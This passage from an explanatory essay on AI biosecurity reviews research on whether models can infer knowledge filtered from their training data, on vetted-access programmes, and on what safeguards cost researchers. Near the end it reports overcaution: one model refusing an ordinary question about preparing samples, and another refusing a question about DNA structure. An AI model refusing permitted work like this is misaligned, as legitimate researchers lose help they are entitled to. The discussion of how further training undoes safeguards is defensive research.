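- It could barely apply two hidden rules in succession, beating the baseline by only 6%, although the team had trained it on combinations of other rules.
- When two unnamed rules generated the examples, it usually failed to identify the pair.

The third failure matters most for cross-domain connections, because Swanson's kind of inference also joins two separate links. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Those models are now long out of date, and GPT-4's better results suggest the ability may improve with scale.

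In later studies, models have mostly inferred patterns in behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then report that they were risk-takers. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it act as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) comes closer to joining separate sources, because its models used facts from earlier training to interpret examples they were given later.

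These results show that the city experiment was not a fluke. But a historical period or a taste for risk takes only a few words to describe, and every training example gives evidence of it. None of these experiments tested whether a model could reconstruct a technical subject.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed a technical subject from models' training data and measured what the models still knew. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't recall the copies.

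They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their full filter used a list of terms to flag documents that might concern hazardous biology, then a small classifier to separate the hazardous documents from ordinary biology among those flagged. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

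The team measured the effect with a public test of harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer without showing the model the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

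This is fairly direct evidence on whether models can infer what was removed. The filtered models were trained on more than nine-tenths of the original documents, including a lot of ordinary science, and still could not supply the missing answers. But the models were small, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the original test. A leading model in 2026 has far more knowledge and reasons far better.

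The effect of filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the added safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms and recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection.

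They also report that the filtered models could use an answer when the prompt included a passage containing it, a limit of filtering that matters for research agents. The team points out that someone who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a good reply when the danger lies in one fact, but a weaker one when the model's contribution is to connect two papers. A person could read both and miss the link, and a filtered model can still reason about what it reads.

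### Filtering by developers

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on tests on harmless subjects. But even the unfiltered model had little of this hazardous knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

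The same study shows how hard it is to define hazardous text. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so the team tried using it to recheck documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way had slightly more weapons knowledge than models trained with no filter. When the team made the filter stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

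Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to preserve more useful knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. As a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they removed medicine and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents only lowered performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology.

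The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that the filter missed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is a mild precedent because it learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Some text may also teach a skill without mentioning the subject, and a classifier that looks for the subject would miss it.

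In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Outsiders know little about what companies filter from their main models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Developers of models trained on biological sequences have been more open. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is their usual safeguard, and two well-known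 models were trained without some kinds of viral data.

Secrecy also makes it harder to see whether a developer has removed more than hazardous material. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from training data.

### Why the two results are compatible

The city experiment and *Deep Ignorance* asked models to recover very different things. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to match the code name to a city it knew. Picking one of about 1,000 famous cities takes ten bits, a short hint in Gowers's terms, and the model had about 1,000 separate clues to each answer.

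A technical subject consists of thousands of facts, many of them experimental results that nobody could have predicted. The remaining text may not contain enough information for a model to infer these results, however well it reasons. A strict filter also removes much of the neighbouring text, where most of the clues would be.

Suppose a procedure depended on 20 missing details, and a model could infer each one 56% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all 20 right about once in 109,000 attempts. If only one detail were missing, it would succeed more than half the time. The 56% rate comes from an unrelated task, but the example shows why deleting a single fact is weak protection. A narrow filter also leaves many surrounding clues, as in the city experiment. Widening the filter removes more of those clues, but also more ordinary science.

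Even a wide filter can miss a connection that nobody has made, because no document states it and each premise may appear in a harmless paper from a different field. A classifier that reads one document at a time is unlikely to flag either paper. Filtering therefore works better against known weapons (CB-1) than novel ones (CB-2), although it may remove one of the premises by chance.

Neither experiment tested extended reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues didn't allow it, and O'Brien and colleagues used short questions, whereas current agents can work on a problem for hours. Rathi and Radford see one advantage for defenders, which is that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, giving monitoring systems more text to check.

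A harmless test could settle much of this question. Developers could remove one branch of medicine from a leading model's training data, give the model time to reason, and ask it for that branch's main findings. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Access for vetted biologists

The other main response is to leave the knowledge in the model and restrict who can use it. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, and by default it keeps data from vetted users' work with the model for 30 days to monitor safety.

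According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company has added extra biology safeguards since July 2025, when it released the first model it rated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations that want fewer restrictions to describe themselves and their intended uses. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology, has a separate application. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers building tools for pandemic preparedness.

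*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes building a similar restriction into training, so that a model keeps hazardous knowledge but withholds it by default. It acknowledges that keeping the knowledge is also risky and recommends using the method alongside other safeguards.

#### What it costs researchers

Extra safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly when averaged over all of science. On a test of scientific research by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, scored 74.6%. But an average can hide large losses in a few subjects, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "create high friction for some researchers".

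bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example. A molecular biologist asked six models how a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and all four open-weight models answered. That is only one question, and the post says that refusals have generally become less of a problem. It also describes them as erratic. In one week, an earlier Claude model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

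SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a more systematic test of 52 models. The test includes 144 harmless biology prompts that every model should answer, and a separate group that models should answer only for verified researchers. On the prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public, the refusal rates of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. The restrictions researchers face therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

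Vetting is probably a bigger obstacle for interdisciplinary researchers than for specialists. A virologist at a large institute can easily show why they need a biology model, but a mathematician with an idea about viruses may have no track record in the subject. Swanson, for example, was an information scientist when he proposed a treatment for Raynaud's. Applicants who must state their intended uses can also describe a planned project more easily than a search for unexpected links, because they can't say in advance where the search will lead. Nobody appears to have measured how much interdisciplinary research the restrictions prevent.

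Credentials aren't enough to show that a person is safe, either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Checking who someone is therefore has to be combined with some monitoring of what they do, which researchers with unpublished ideas or confidential data may be reluctant to accept.

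Developers could combine the two responses. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which a developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a restricted database when a trusted user needs the database.

Either arrangement could create a new problem for people working outside their own field. They can see from a refusal that something is missing, but some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent, false answers to medical questions. A physicist might miss errors that a doctor would notice. Further training can reduce this risk. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the version with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one.
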